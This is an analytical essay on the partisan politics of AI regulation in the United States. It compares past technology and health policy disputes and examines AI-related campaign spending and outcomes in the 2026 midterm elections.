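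The two launches also differed more than Kahan and Landrum suggest. They date the approval of the hepatitis B vaccine to the late 1990s, but regulators approved the first version in 1981 for high-risk groups such as gay men, people who injected drugs and health workers. Officials recommended it for every infant only ten years later, after news reports began describing the disease as a threat to everyone. Legislators proposed making Gardasil compulsory only months after it went on sale. Some parents and doctors may simply have wanted to wait for more evidence. The Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, reported in 2007 that critics of the HPV mandates included mainstream public health organizations as well as conservatives who favoured abstinence.

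The recommendation to give infants the hepatitis B vaccine had also "caused considerable controversy" by 1999, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Critics Question Safety of Hepatitis B Vaccine* (1999). Pew's *Doctors Call for Moratorium on Hepatitis B Vaccine* (1999) reported that a group of Arizona physicians demanded a moratorium that summer on giving the vaccine to schoolchildren. By then 41 states already required it, and neither party took up the complaint.

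The psychologist Sander van der Linden argued in 2016 that the underlying theory, Kahan's "cultural cognition", is more an account of why Americans with opposing politics disagree over a few contentious subjects than a theory of culture or thinking. If so, it describes the HPV dispute well but can't predict which vaccine will be disputed next. It also concerns cultural groups rather than parties. The HPV dispute was cultural before it was partisan, since a Republican governor issued the first mandate and a Republican legislature cancelled it.

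A health board could add a vaccine with one decision that few people noticed, but Merck needed dozens of legislatures to pass a bill, and a bill can fail at many steps. Vaccine critics have generally had more success stopping such bills than passing their own.

### Hepatitis B after 2023

The agreement over hepatitis B lasted about 25 years. A study of more than 12 million infants found that the share vaccinated soon after birth peaked at 83.5% in February 2023 and fell to 73.2% by August 2025, according to PhillyVoice's *Newborn vaccination against hepatitis B declined* (2026). The drop followed a mid-2023 appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who linked the vaccine to autism, but the researchers did not attribute it to any one cause. Kennedy was then running for the Democratic presidential nomination, so the early decline can't be explained simply by Republicans following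 their own party. HealthDay's *Fewer Newborns Are Getting The Hepatitis B Shot At Birth* (2026) reports a rate of 65.6% in June 2026, based on more recent records.

Kennedy became President Trump's health secretary in 2025 and dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips, 2026, *US judge blocks Kennedy’s efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy*). That December, the new members voted to stop recommending the hepatitis B shot at birth for most infants. Trump called this "a very good decision" (The New York Sun, 2025, *Trump Orders Review of All Childhood Vaccines*). His approval gave Republicans a clear party cue. Legal challenges were still holding up the change in late November 2026 (Chatlani, 2026, *Newborn vaccination rates for hepatitis B drop sharply*).

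In August 2026 Trump signed an order with his own list of recommended vaccines. Legal scholars doubt that the order can change the official schedule, according to *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026). The order's text, reposted in The Random Archivist's *New U.S. "Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations"*, still recommends the HPV vaccine, which had caused so much conflict in 2007, for all children. The hepatitis B vaccine, which states had adopted quietly, is now recommended only for high-risk groups or after a family has discussed it with a doctor.

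Voters now differ by party on the hepatitis B vaccine too. In January 2026, 85% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans were confident that it was safe, according to the health research organization KFF. KFF's *Very Few Parents Report Skipping or Delaying the Hepatitis B Vaccine* reports that 13% of Republican parents and 3% of Democratic parents had skipped or delayed it for their children. The partisan gap is smaller for some other vaccines. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2026) reports that a month later, 92% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans said vaccines for diseases such as measles were safe for children, figures that had changed little since 2020. Party leaders can apparently reopen a settled question, though hepatitis B was an easier target than measles because many people think of it as a disease of adults.

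### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some websites or charging others for faster delivery. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), under a Republican chairman, unanimously adopted a statement of similar principles. The next year both the liberal group MoveOn and the Christian Coalition campaigned for a net neutrality law. Most Republicans in Congress voted against one. When the FCC issued binding rules in 2010, its three Democrats voted for them and its two Republicans voted against.

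President Obama sharpened the division. After a court threw out most of the 2010 rules, he called in November 2014 for the FCC to regulate broadband much like telephone service. Senator Ted Cruz responded by calling net neutrality "Obamacare for the Internet". Two months later, senior Republicans, including Senator John Thune, drafted a bill that would have banned blocking, slowing and paid fast lanes but denied the FCC the broader powers Obama wanted. By then the parties disagreed more about which legal tool to use than about what providers should be forbidden to do.

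The FCC adopted Obama's approach to net neutrality in 2015, repealed it in 2017 under Trump and restored it in 2024 under Biden. All three votes were 3 to 2 along party lines. In January 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC had no authority to impose the rules.

Voters did not follow. Shortly before the 2017 repeal, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed a sample of voters and showed them arguments from each side. Afterwards, 83% opposed the repeal, including 75% of Republicans. Many respondents had probably never thought about the subject before the briefing, which may be why their agreement had so little effect. In 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to undo the repeal, with three Republicans in favour, but House leaders never held a vote and faced little punishment for it.

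The states offered more protection. California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, and it survived a broadband industry challenge in a federal appeals court. Majorities of voters in both parties also want stricter AI rules, but the history of net neutrality suggests that public support alone won't keep a federal agency's rules in place after a new president takes office.

### COVID-19

COVID-19 measures divided voters within weeks. At a rally on 28 February 2020, Trump called Democrats' criticism of his response to the virus "their new hoax". *Pandemic Politics* (2022), by the political scientists Shana Gadarian, Sara Wallace Goodman and Thomas Pepinsky, describes a survey of 3,000 Americans that began three weeks later and continued over the following year. In the first round, Republicans were already less worried than Democrats and less likely to report following the CDC's health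 advice. Party predicted people's behaviour and opinions more consistently than anything else the researchers measured. They blame the divide mainly on Trump, who played down the danger when he could have rallied both parties against it.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support limits on cross-border trade and travel, while Democrats preferred having the government pay for tests and treatment. These are familiar positions, so part of the split came from the remedies rather than from Trump's cues. Geography may also have contributed, because the outbreak began in large cities where more Democrats live. Politicians could still cooperate on spending, and the Senate passed a relief package of about $2 trillion by 96 votes to 0 in March 2020, after the survey had found voters divided.

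COVID-19 vaccination is a partial test of negative cues, because a Republican administration paid for the vaccines' development and a Democratic one distributed most of them. The figures come from Pew Research Center surveys that asked whether people would get a vaccine or already had.

| Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 79% | 65% | 14 |
| September 2020 | 58% | 44% | 14 |
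| February 2021 | 83% | 56% | 27 |

Willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine fell by 21 points among both Democrats and Republicans while Trump was promising one before the election. If Democrats had been reacting against Trump, their willingness should have fallen further than Republicans' did. The gap between the parties nearly doubled after Biden took office, but Republicans had also become more willing, though more slowly than Democrats. Up to that point, there is little sign that either party turned against the vaccine because the other supported it.

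Resistance hardened once the government moved from offering vaccines to requiring them. In January 2022, the Supreme Court blocked Biden's rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested, and most other restrictions ended within about a year. Voters were still divided in January 2026, when KFF found that 79% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were confident that COVID-19 vaccines were safe, a gap more than twice as wide as the one for the hepatitis B vaccine.

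### Genetically modified food

Many Americans distrust genetically modified food, but their distrust has little to do with party. In a 2016 Pew survey, about four in ten people in each party thought it was worse for health than other food. Neither party's presidents made the issue a cause. The Food and Drug Administration decided under George H. W. Bush that most such foods needed no special approval, and the Clinton administration kept that policy.

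Campaigners turned to the states for mandatory labels. Vermont passed a labelling law in 2014, and food companies, which did not want to print different packages for different states, asked Congress to override state labelling laws. In March 2016 a Senate bill to replace state laws with a voluntary label won 48 votes, 12 short of the number needed to end debate. Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat, then negotiated a compromise. Companies would have to disclose genetically modified ingredients, but they could do it with a code that shoppers scan with a phone. The compromise passed the Senate 63 to 30 and the House 306 to 117, and companies have had to comply with the disclosure rules since 2022.

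Both parties have senators from farming states, which probably helped keep the dispute from following party lines. The law was also mild, since it required information and banned nothing. Campaigners complained that a scannable code would hide the facts from most shoppers. The most important point for AI is the order of events, since the food industry could not get preemption by offering a voluntary standard but got it within four months once it accepted a compulsory one.

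### The ozone treaty

The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 in March 1988. The treaty limits chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals then common in refrigerators and foam, because they destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The dispute over it took place inside a Republican administration. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, while Secretary of State George Shultz and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted a treaty. President Reagan sided with Shultz.

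Manufacturers fought further limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the early 1980s. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, accepted the need for an international agreement, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), emphasized that the Environmental Protection Agency had estimated the Montreal Protocol's benefits to the United States at more than 100 times its costs, mostly because it would prevent deaths from skin cancer. Legislators considering climate or AI proposals rarely have an estimate that favorable.

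The treaty has lasted. Some House Republicans, including Tom DeLay, tried and failed to repeal the phase-out in 1995. In 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to extend the treaty to another group of chemicals, with 21 Republicans in favour and strong backing from American manufacturers. No senator had opposed the original treaty, so even this subject had become somewhat more partisan.

### Cryptocurrency

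Cryptocurrency was becoming a partisan issue by 2024. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had promised to build an "anti-crypto army", and Biden's financial regulators had sued several of the largest firms. Trump, who once called Bitcoin a scam, courted the industry during his campaign. The industry could have backed only Republicans in response.

The cryptocurrency industry supported candidates in both parties. The crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz provided most of the funding for the super PAC Fairshake. Fairshake and its two affiliates, one for each party's candidates, spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. They spent about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate's banking committee, and about $10 million each to support two Democratic candidates for the Senate, Ruben Gallego in Arizona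 and Elissa Slotkin in Michigan. Brown lost and the other two won. Most of the advertisements did not mention cryptocurrency.

In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must hold safe assets worth at least as much as the tokens they have sold. The industry wanted the law because federal rules would make its product respectable. The bill almost failed in May, when Senate Democrats, whose support it needed to reach 60 votes, objected to weak safeguards and to the Trump family's crypto business. After changes to the text, 18 Democrats helped pass it by 68 to 30. The House passed it by 308 to 122, with 102 Democrats in favour.

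On the day of that vote, the House also voted 219 to 210 to stop the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital dollar, with only two Democrats in support. The same legislators were voting on digital money in both cases, but Republicans presented the digital dollar as a threat of government surveillance, while the stablecoin bill offered something to both businesses and regulators.

It is hard to say how much Fairshake's money mattered. Brown was running in a state that Trump won by 11 points, and Republicans might have passed a similar bill anyway. Leicht thinks the money worked mainly through fear. Few legislators had strong feelings about cryptocurrency and few voters would reward them for opposing it, so they lost almost nothing by giving way. After a few well-publicized defeats, nobody had a reason to risk becoming the next target. In an October 2024 Pew survey, 63% of adults had little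 or no confidence that cryptocurrency was safe and reliable, but very few of them based their vote on the issue.

Leicht doubts that the AI super PACs modelled on Fairshake can repeat its success. Voters care about AI's effects on jobs and children, so a legislator may gain more support by opposing the industry than the industry can take away. Candidates can also win support by presenting themselves as targets of big technology companies, and rival donors can match the super PACs' spending. The comparison still shows that an industry seeking a law has good reason to stay on good terms with both parties.

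### Factors that recur

The table sets out the seven cases.

| Case | First party label | Voters | What was enacted | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B vaccine | None in the 1990s; Trump and Kennedy in 2025 | No party dispute at first; 24-point gap on safety in 2026 | School requirements in 47 states by 2000 | About 25 years before federal advice came under attack |
| HPV vaccine | No clear one | Divided by cultural outlook | Requirements in a few states | Yes, but few states followed |
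| Net neutrality | Votes in Congress in 2006, then Obama in 2014 | Majorities of both parties in favour | FCC rules in 2010, 2015 and 2024 | No |
| COVID-19 measures | Trump in February 2020 | Divided within weeks | Relief laws, state restrictions, federal vaccine rules | Mostly temporary |
| Genetically modified food | None | Similar in both parties | National labelling law, 2016 | Yes |
| Ozone treaty | None | No clear party dispute | Treaty approved 83 to 0, 1988 | Yes, and extended in 2022 |
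| Cryptocurrency | Democratic critics, then Trump in 2024 | Mostly wary, few voted on it | Stablecoin law, 2025 | Too early to tell |

The most divisive disputes had become tied to older ones. HPV vaccine mandates were linked to arguments about teenage sex, COVID-19 rules to arguments about personal freedom, and net neutrality to arguments about government control of business. State legislators were likewise more divided over AI bills that touched on race or insurance. Genetically modified food and the ozone layer had weaker links to older disputes.

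Business support also helped. By the time Congress voted on food labels, the ozone treaty and stablecoins, leading companies wanted a national law or had accepted one. Broadband providers, by contrast, fought the FCC's strictest rules throughout. But Merck was the strongest supporter of HPV mandates, and its support hurt them because it so obviously stood to profit. AI companies that ask for regulation could face the same problem, since critics already accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would hurt its competitors.

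A president's support polarizes an issue less consistently than Frances Lee's research on the Senate suggests. Obama's statement hardened the split on net neutrality, but Reagan backed the ozone treaty and no Democrat voted against it. Clinton campaigned for childhood vaccination in 1993, just as the hepatitis B requirements were spreading, and Republicans did not turn against them. Leaving decisions to an agency does not reliably prevent a partisan split either. Doing so kept hepatitis B out of politics for years, but the FCC's members split by party almost as reliably as Congress does.

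### Why seven cases can't prove a cause

Any of these patterns could be a coincidence. Suppose each of the seven cases is either partisan or not, and some irrelevant feature has a 50% chance of being present in each. The feature has a 1 in 64 chance of matching the results perfectly or being their exact opposite. Someone who considers 20 such features has about a 27% chance of finding at least one that seems to explain every case. Real explanations also combine several features. Five features that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them.

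The cases are also a biased sample. People write about HPV vaccination because it went badly and the ozone treaty because it went well, and they overlook the many technical rules that passed or failed without a fight. The results depend on when they are judged, since hepatitis B vaccination would have seemed a lasting success in 2000 but not in 2026. The cases are not independent, either. Anger over COVID-19 vaccines probably spread to hepatitis B vaccination, and Andreessen Horowitz funded both Fairshake and the AI industry's super PAC.

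A better test would start with every technology bill introduced in several legislatures over a decade, including those that died in committee. Researchers would record each bill's sponsor, policy tool, business support and links to older disputes before looking at how the parties voted. Jacobson and colleagues did some of this for state AI bills, but only those that passed.

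## What the 2026 midterm elections showed

The midterms of 3 November 2026 were the first general election in which groups spent heavily both for and against AI rules. The AI industry's main network backed friendly candidates in both parties, an Anthropic-funded rival backed safety-minded candidates in both, and two newer groups mostly attacked Republicans. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and gained more than 40 House seats, so almost any strategy that favoured Democrats would have looked successful.

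### Three strategies

Leading the Future, the AI industry's political network, wants one national law to replace state AI laws and copied its methods from the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. It supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. As of June, the three candidates who had benefited most from its money were all Democrats, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

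Public First also works with both parties. Brad Carson, a former Democratic representative, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, founded it to support binding rules for leading AI developers. Its super PACs are Jobs and Democracy, for Democrats, and Defending Our Values, for Republicans. Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's gifts on elections, and that Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network.

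Both networks ran ads that had little to do with AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), one ad told Utah voters that President Trump had praised Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and another said that Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, stood up to drug companies. These ads used party cues to make a candidate popular within one party, without telling voters which side of the AI dispute had paid for them.

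Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together talked about AI openly. Guardrails raised $11.7 million, partly from AI company employees and teachers' unions, and says it wants to make the industry's money "politically toxic". Tomorrow Together, led by Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, spent $6.5 million, according to the Associated Press' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails, told Curi (2026) in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Republican leaders opposed what most Americans want on AI and that Democrats should take up the issue "boldly". This comes close to responding in kind, but Guardrails also opposed some Democrats, and others in the party complained that this could help elect Republicans.

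By 6 November, the industry side had spent $27.9 million and the groups that want stronger rules had spent $44.4 million, according to a Transformer count that Gage cites. The count covers independent expenditures, which pay for messages for or against a federal candidate without the campaign's involvement. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives much higher totals from Bloomberg, at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First. Public First supplied the second figure. These totals probably include other kinds of spending, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future put into the Florida governor's race. The November count is provisional because committees had until 3 December to file their post-election reports.

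Most of the AI super PACs' money went to primaries, which decide the winner in districts that one party dominates. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The November results are therefore evidence about only a small part of what the groups did.

### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in Manhattan for the House seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, entered the race in October 2025. The act requires AI companies to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents. Bores raised $1.2 million on the first day of his campaign, and Transformer reported that posts on LessWrong had urged safety advocates to donate. Leading the Future chose him as its first target in November, when he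 was not close to being the frontrunner, according to Semafor.

According to WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, an early advertisement argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Other advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose technology immigration officers use in deportations. Common Dreams' *'What Oligarchy Looks Like'* reported that current and former Palantir employees called that attack deceptive, because the company was much less involved in deportations when Bores worked there. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale also backed Leading the Future. With the Palantir advertisements, the industry used Democrats' dislike of Trump's immigration policy to try to link AI safety's best-known candidate, a Democrat, to the right.

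Think Big spent $8.3 million against Bores, and Jobs and Democracy spent about $15 million for him, according to CNBC figures summarized in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Other donors who wanted AI rules, including the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, brought the total on his side to $19 million, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026). Micah Lasher, another state legislator and Nadler's protégé, beat Bores 39% to 35%. Lasher told the two AI companies on election night that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you", Fortune (2026) reports.

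People disagree about why Bores lost. He blamed AI "oligarchs". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had polled in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin also pointed out that the super PAC did not celebrate the defeat. According to an article on Encode AI's website, Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores, because Lasher favours a moratorium on data centres.

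Both explanations could be right. Suppose the hostile advertisements lowered Bores's vote share by 6 points, but the attention and donations they provoked raised it by 15. Without the advertisements he would have finished with 26%, so Leading the Future would have helped him overall. If the advertisements had drawn the same support without turning any voters against him, he would have reached 41% and probably won. Nobody has published evidence that separates the two effects, but Bores clearly did not lose because his side had less money.

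The contest also shows little about whether voters punish candidates for supporting AI rules. Lasher was hardly the industry's candidate, and he had local advantages, including his ties to Nadler. The result may have mattered more for its effect on donors. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said he would not give again. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) says the super PAC reported no new donations from July to September. A legislator who followed the race could have learned that the industry would spend $8 million to punish an opponent and that the opponent's allies might spend twice as much.

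### Who won in November

Forty-one of the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported won seats in Congress, with two races still undecided when Bloomberg counted. Ten of the 17 candidates Public First supported won. These records mostly reflect how each network chose its candidates, since Leading the Future gave heavily to people in safe seats. Its largest general-election spending was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Two committees in its network spent $4.8 million on her behalf, and she lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

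The table shows results that Gage lists for the main candidates each side supported or opposed. It leaves out most of the safe seats.

| Group | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (supported) | Moskowitz won | Graham, Flint and Buckhout lost |
| Public First (supported) | Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks and Wiener won | Ricketts won; De La Cruz, Marques, Singer and Mealer lost |
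| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together (opposed) | Gomez lost | Husted, Marshall, Ciscomani, Barrett, Van Orden, Bresnahan, Feely, Flint and Buckhout lost |

Gage counts 11 targets of the two attacking groups, all of whom lost. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is counted twice because both groups opposed him, so the total represents ten people.

The table names 21 different candidates, with Flint and Buckhout each appearing twice. Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose, without considering AI, would have been right for 19 of them. In Florida's 25th district, the two networks had helped opposing nominees win their primaries. Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat with industry support, beat Scott Singer, the Republican with support from Public First.

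The attacking groups' perfect record is therefore weak evidence that attacks work. If each of the nine Republicans had an 80% chance of losing without any AI money, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 13% of the time. The true chance would be higher, because one national swing affected them all. Jimmy Gomez's defeat in Los Angeles is more informative, since a Democratic wave can't explain a Democrat's loss. Guardrails spent more than $1 million against Gomez, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, and another $300,000 for the challenger who beat him. But the result of a single race can have many local causes.

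The results are also weak evidence that supporting safety-minded Republicans fails. Most of the Republicans Public First supported lost, but so did many other Republicans that year. The four defeated Republicans in the table had won their party's nomination, so support from a safety group did not turn too many Republican primary voters against them. Those voters may not have known about the group's support, because the advertisements rarely mentioned AI.

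A better test would compare the swing to the Democrats in districts where the groups spent money with the swing in similar districts where they did not. Researchers would also have to account for the groups' tendency to choose races that already looked winnable.

Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom the Leading the Future network helped elect governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among those the network helped most, called for federal guardrails.

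### How much AI mattered to voters

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Other polls seem to contradict this. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue in a New York Times/Siena poll, and 3% chose AI as the country's most important problem in a Reuters/Ipsos poll.

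The polls measured different things. A voter can name several major factors in their vote but only one most important issue, and a question that mentions AI reminds people of it. Neither kind of question shows whether AI changed anyone's vote, since a loyal Democrat who called it crucial would probably have voted Democratic anyway. If one in 50 of the voters in that 56% had switched from the Republicans to the Democrats because of AI, that would be about 1.1% of all voters and would change the margin between the parties by 2.2 points. That is enough to decide a close race but not to produce a wave election.

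The day after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. But The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican consultant, put the Iran war and its effects at home among voters' top concerns, but thought the party's association with "runaway AI" had not helped (McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, *Big Tech goes down with GOP*). AI could have added to anger about prices, jobs and corruption without being many people's main reason to vote.

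Campaigners behaved as if AI mattered to the election. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending, just ahead of crime. A Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats for their own ties to data centres, so at least some Republicans saw closeness to the industry as a weakness in either party. Democrats increasingly see AI as an advantage for their party. Flaherty said after the election that voters had begun the campaign unsure whom to trust on AI and that Trump had since given Democrats the lead. His group is now spending $1.1 million on research on how to talk to voters about AI before 2028.

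### Data centres and severe risk

Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* reports that 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning and approval rules. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for companies seeking tax breaks (Semafor, cited in Merchant, *A generative election*, 2026). Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, so these places may be more hostile to data centres than the rest of the country.

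These votes are weak evidence of people's views on testing AI models for dangerous abilities, because such testing would not reduce a data centre's noise or its effect on electricity bills. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe may not object to a data centre. Lasher and Bores differed in roughly this way. Lasher supported a data centre moratorium, while Bores, who wrote an AI safety law, did not.

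A CNBC survey before the election found that 63% of registered voters would oppose an AI data centre within ten miles of home, and 52% wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passed rules. The two percentages alone imply only that between 15% and 52% of voters held both views.

An advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction, and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned extinction in his victory speech. But ynet, summarizing Politico's account of the election, attributes the pro-regulation side's success to its focus on jobs, children and above all data centres. Democrats ran 659 advertisements that mentioned data centres, compared with none between 2020 and 2024. Many new members therefore owe their seats more to voters' anger about data centres than to concern about catastrophe, and could satisfy those voters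 without passing a law on dangerous models.

### What the new Congress can do

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. They can then hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican votes or the president's signature, and The National Law Review expects this oversight to come first. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before a model's release and mandatory incident reports.

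Turning those ideas into law is harder, because Democrats will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster and Trump can veto the bill. Even if Democrats hold the 261 House seats that Hashim thought possible the morning after the election, overriding a veto would take 29 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member voted.

Hashim expects a strong law anyway, perhaps within a few months, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. He argues that defeated Republicans will be more willing to defy Trump, that AI companies will soften their opposition, and that Trump himself might sign. The National Law Review is more doubtful and considers measures that already have bipartisan support, such as children's online safety and export controls on chips, the most likely to pass. Trump's promise to veto legislation led by Democrats supports the more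 cautious forecast, though he has changed his position on AI testing before.

Preemption could block a deal even if both parties want safety tests. In Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026), Blair Levin, a former Federal Communications Commission official, predicted that Democrats would refuse to broadly override state AI laws and that Trump was unlikely to sign a bill that left them in place. Swarztrauber thought a narrower deal was possible, with federal law overriding state rules only on safety testing. He also said that losing the Senate could push Republicans towards tougher AI bills.

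Democrats disagree among themselves too. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that progressives favour moratoriums and taxes to protect workers, while others want to start with disclosure rules that California and New York already have. A third group supports independent audits of advanced models and limits on chip exports. Each Democratic senator who rejects a bill raises the number of Republican votes it needs, so a bill that needed four would need seven if three moderate Democrats rejected it over a data centre moratorium.

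## Whether safety advocates should respond in kind

Responding in kind would mean answering partisan attacks on AI safety by tying the cause to the Democratic Party and attacking the Republican Party. Democrats won the midterms in a landslide after many of their candidates attacked the AI industry, and some safety advocates take this as a sign that they should openly side with the Democrats. But a new federal law still needs the votes of four Republican senators and, in practice, President Trump's signature. The case against responding in kind is fairly strong while advocates need Republican votes, though that is no reason to leave attacks unanswered.

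### Answering an attack without joining a party

Advocates can answer a false charge on its merits. Roytburg reported that David Sacks had claimed billionaires manufactured Americans' dislike of AI. Advocates could reply by publishing what the donors paid for, without mentioning Republicans. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz took this approach in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode of the All-In Podcast*, a long response to an episode in which Sacks and others attacked people worried about AI. Mowshowitz called many of their claims nonsense, but he also noted that the speakers had repeatedly agreed that AI poses a real existential risk, and he treated this as a chance to "extend an olive branch".

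Advocates can also criticize what an official did. "White House officials told a Utah legislator to drop a safety bill and named no changes that would satisfy them" is harsh, but it would be just as fair if the officials were Democrats. "Republicans want to stop states from protecting children" instead blames a whole party, including Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill.

Advocates can build public support with either approach. A campaign can recruit in churches and unions without mentioning a party, or by promising to beat Republicans. Some messages are hard to classify. Wimbish quotes a Guardrails Alliance advertisement warning that "AI oligarchs and one of Trump's biggest donors" were spending millions to buy a congressional seat. Voters may reasonably want to know who is paying for a campaign, but the mention of Trump is also a party cue that could lead Republicans to infer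 that people who want AI rules are on the other side.

The argument against responding in kind has four premises: lasting rules need votes from both parties, joining one party loses more support than it gains, the people blocking rules want division, and experts lose credibility when they act as partisans.

### Whether lasting rules need both parties

Most of the evidence comes from the political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee. In *One Obstacle among Many* (2022), they tracked 284 priorities that majority parties in Congress set between 1985 and 2020. They took the priorities from party leaders' opening speeches and from the bill numbers reserved for leaders, then used news coverage to judge how much of each the party achieved.

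| What the majority party got | One party held Congress and the presidency (69 priorities) | Divided government (215 priorities) |
|---|---|---|
| Most of what it wanted | 35% | 15% |
| Some of what it wanted | 22% | 34% |
| Nothing | 43% | 51% |

Full control more than doubled a party's chance of a clear win, but the party still failed completely on more than 40% of its priorities. Disagreement within the majority caused more failures than the filibuster did. Democrats may repeat this pattern on AI. A party insider told Irwin and colleagues after the midterms that "there is no plan", only "various tribes warring in the dark".

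Curry and Lee (2020) report in *Unified or divided government?* that about 90% of laws pass the House with majorities of both parties in favour. They found only 19 priorities in 35 years that a majority pushed through over strong minority opposition. A University of Maryland news release gives a stricter count of 10 clear successes without minority support, or 4% of 254 priorities. Curry and Lee think polarization has made broad agreement more necessary, because few moderates remain for a majority to win over one at a time. A Republican staffer told them that members "tend to go in groups". If so, Democrats who need four Republican senators in 2027 may have to satisfy many more or get none.

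These figures describe how laws passed, and a law that passed with votes from both parties may have started as a partisan bill. Curry and Lee found that in 38% of successes under one-party control, and 60% under divided government, the majority opened with a strong partisan proposal and then dropped the controversial parts. An aggressive start therefore doesn't rule out a deal. But the minority has to be free to accept the milder bill, which is harder once its voters see the whole subject as the other party's cause. The parts the majority drops may also be the ones that matter most for safety, such as penalties or the power to block a release.

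Laws that one party passes alone sometimes last. The Affordable Care Act passed without Republican votes, and Republicans still could not agree on how to replace it when they had full control of Congress and the presidency in 2017. The 2022 climate law, also passed by one party, lost many of its provisions within three years. An AI safety law might have fewer defenders than either, because few people would notice if companies stopped testing AI models, while millions would have noticed losing their health insurance.

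### Whether joining a party loses more support than it gains

Nicholson found that endorsements by Obama and McCain turned the other party's voters against a policy without winning over the candidate's own. On AI rules, Democrats also have little room to become more favourable. In the Annenberg survey from summer 2026, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. A Democratic campaign could convert at most the remaining 20% of Democrats, while risking the support of a majority of Republicans.

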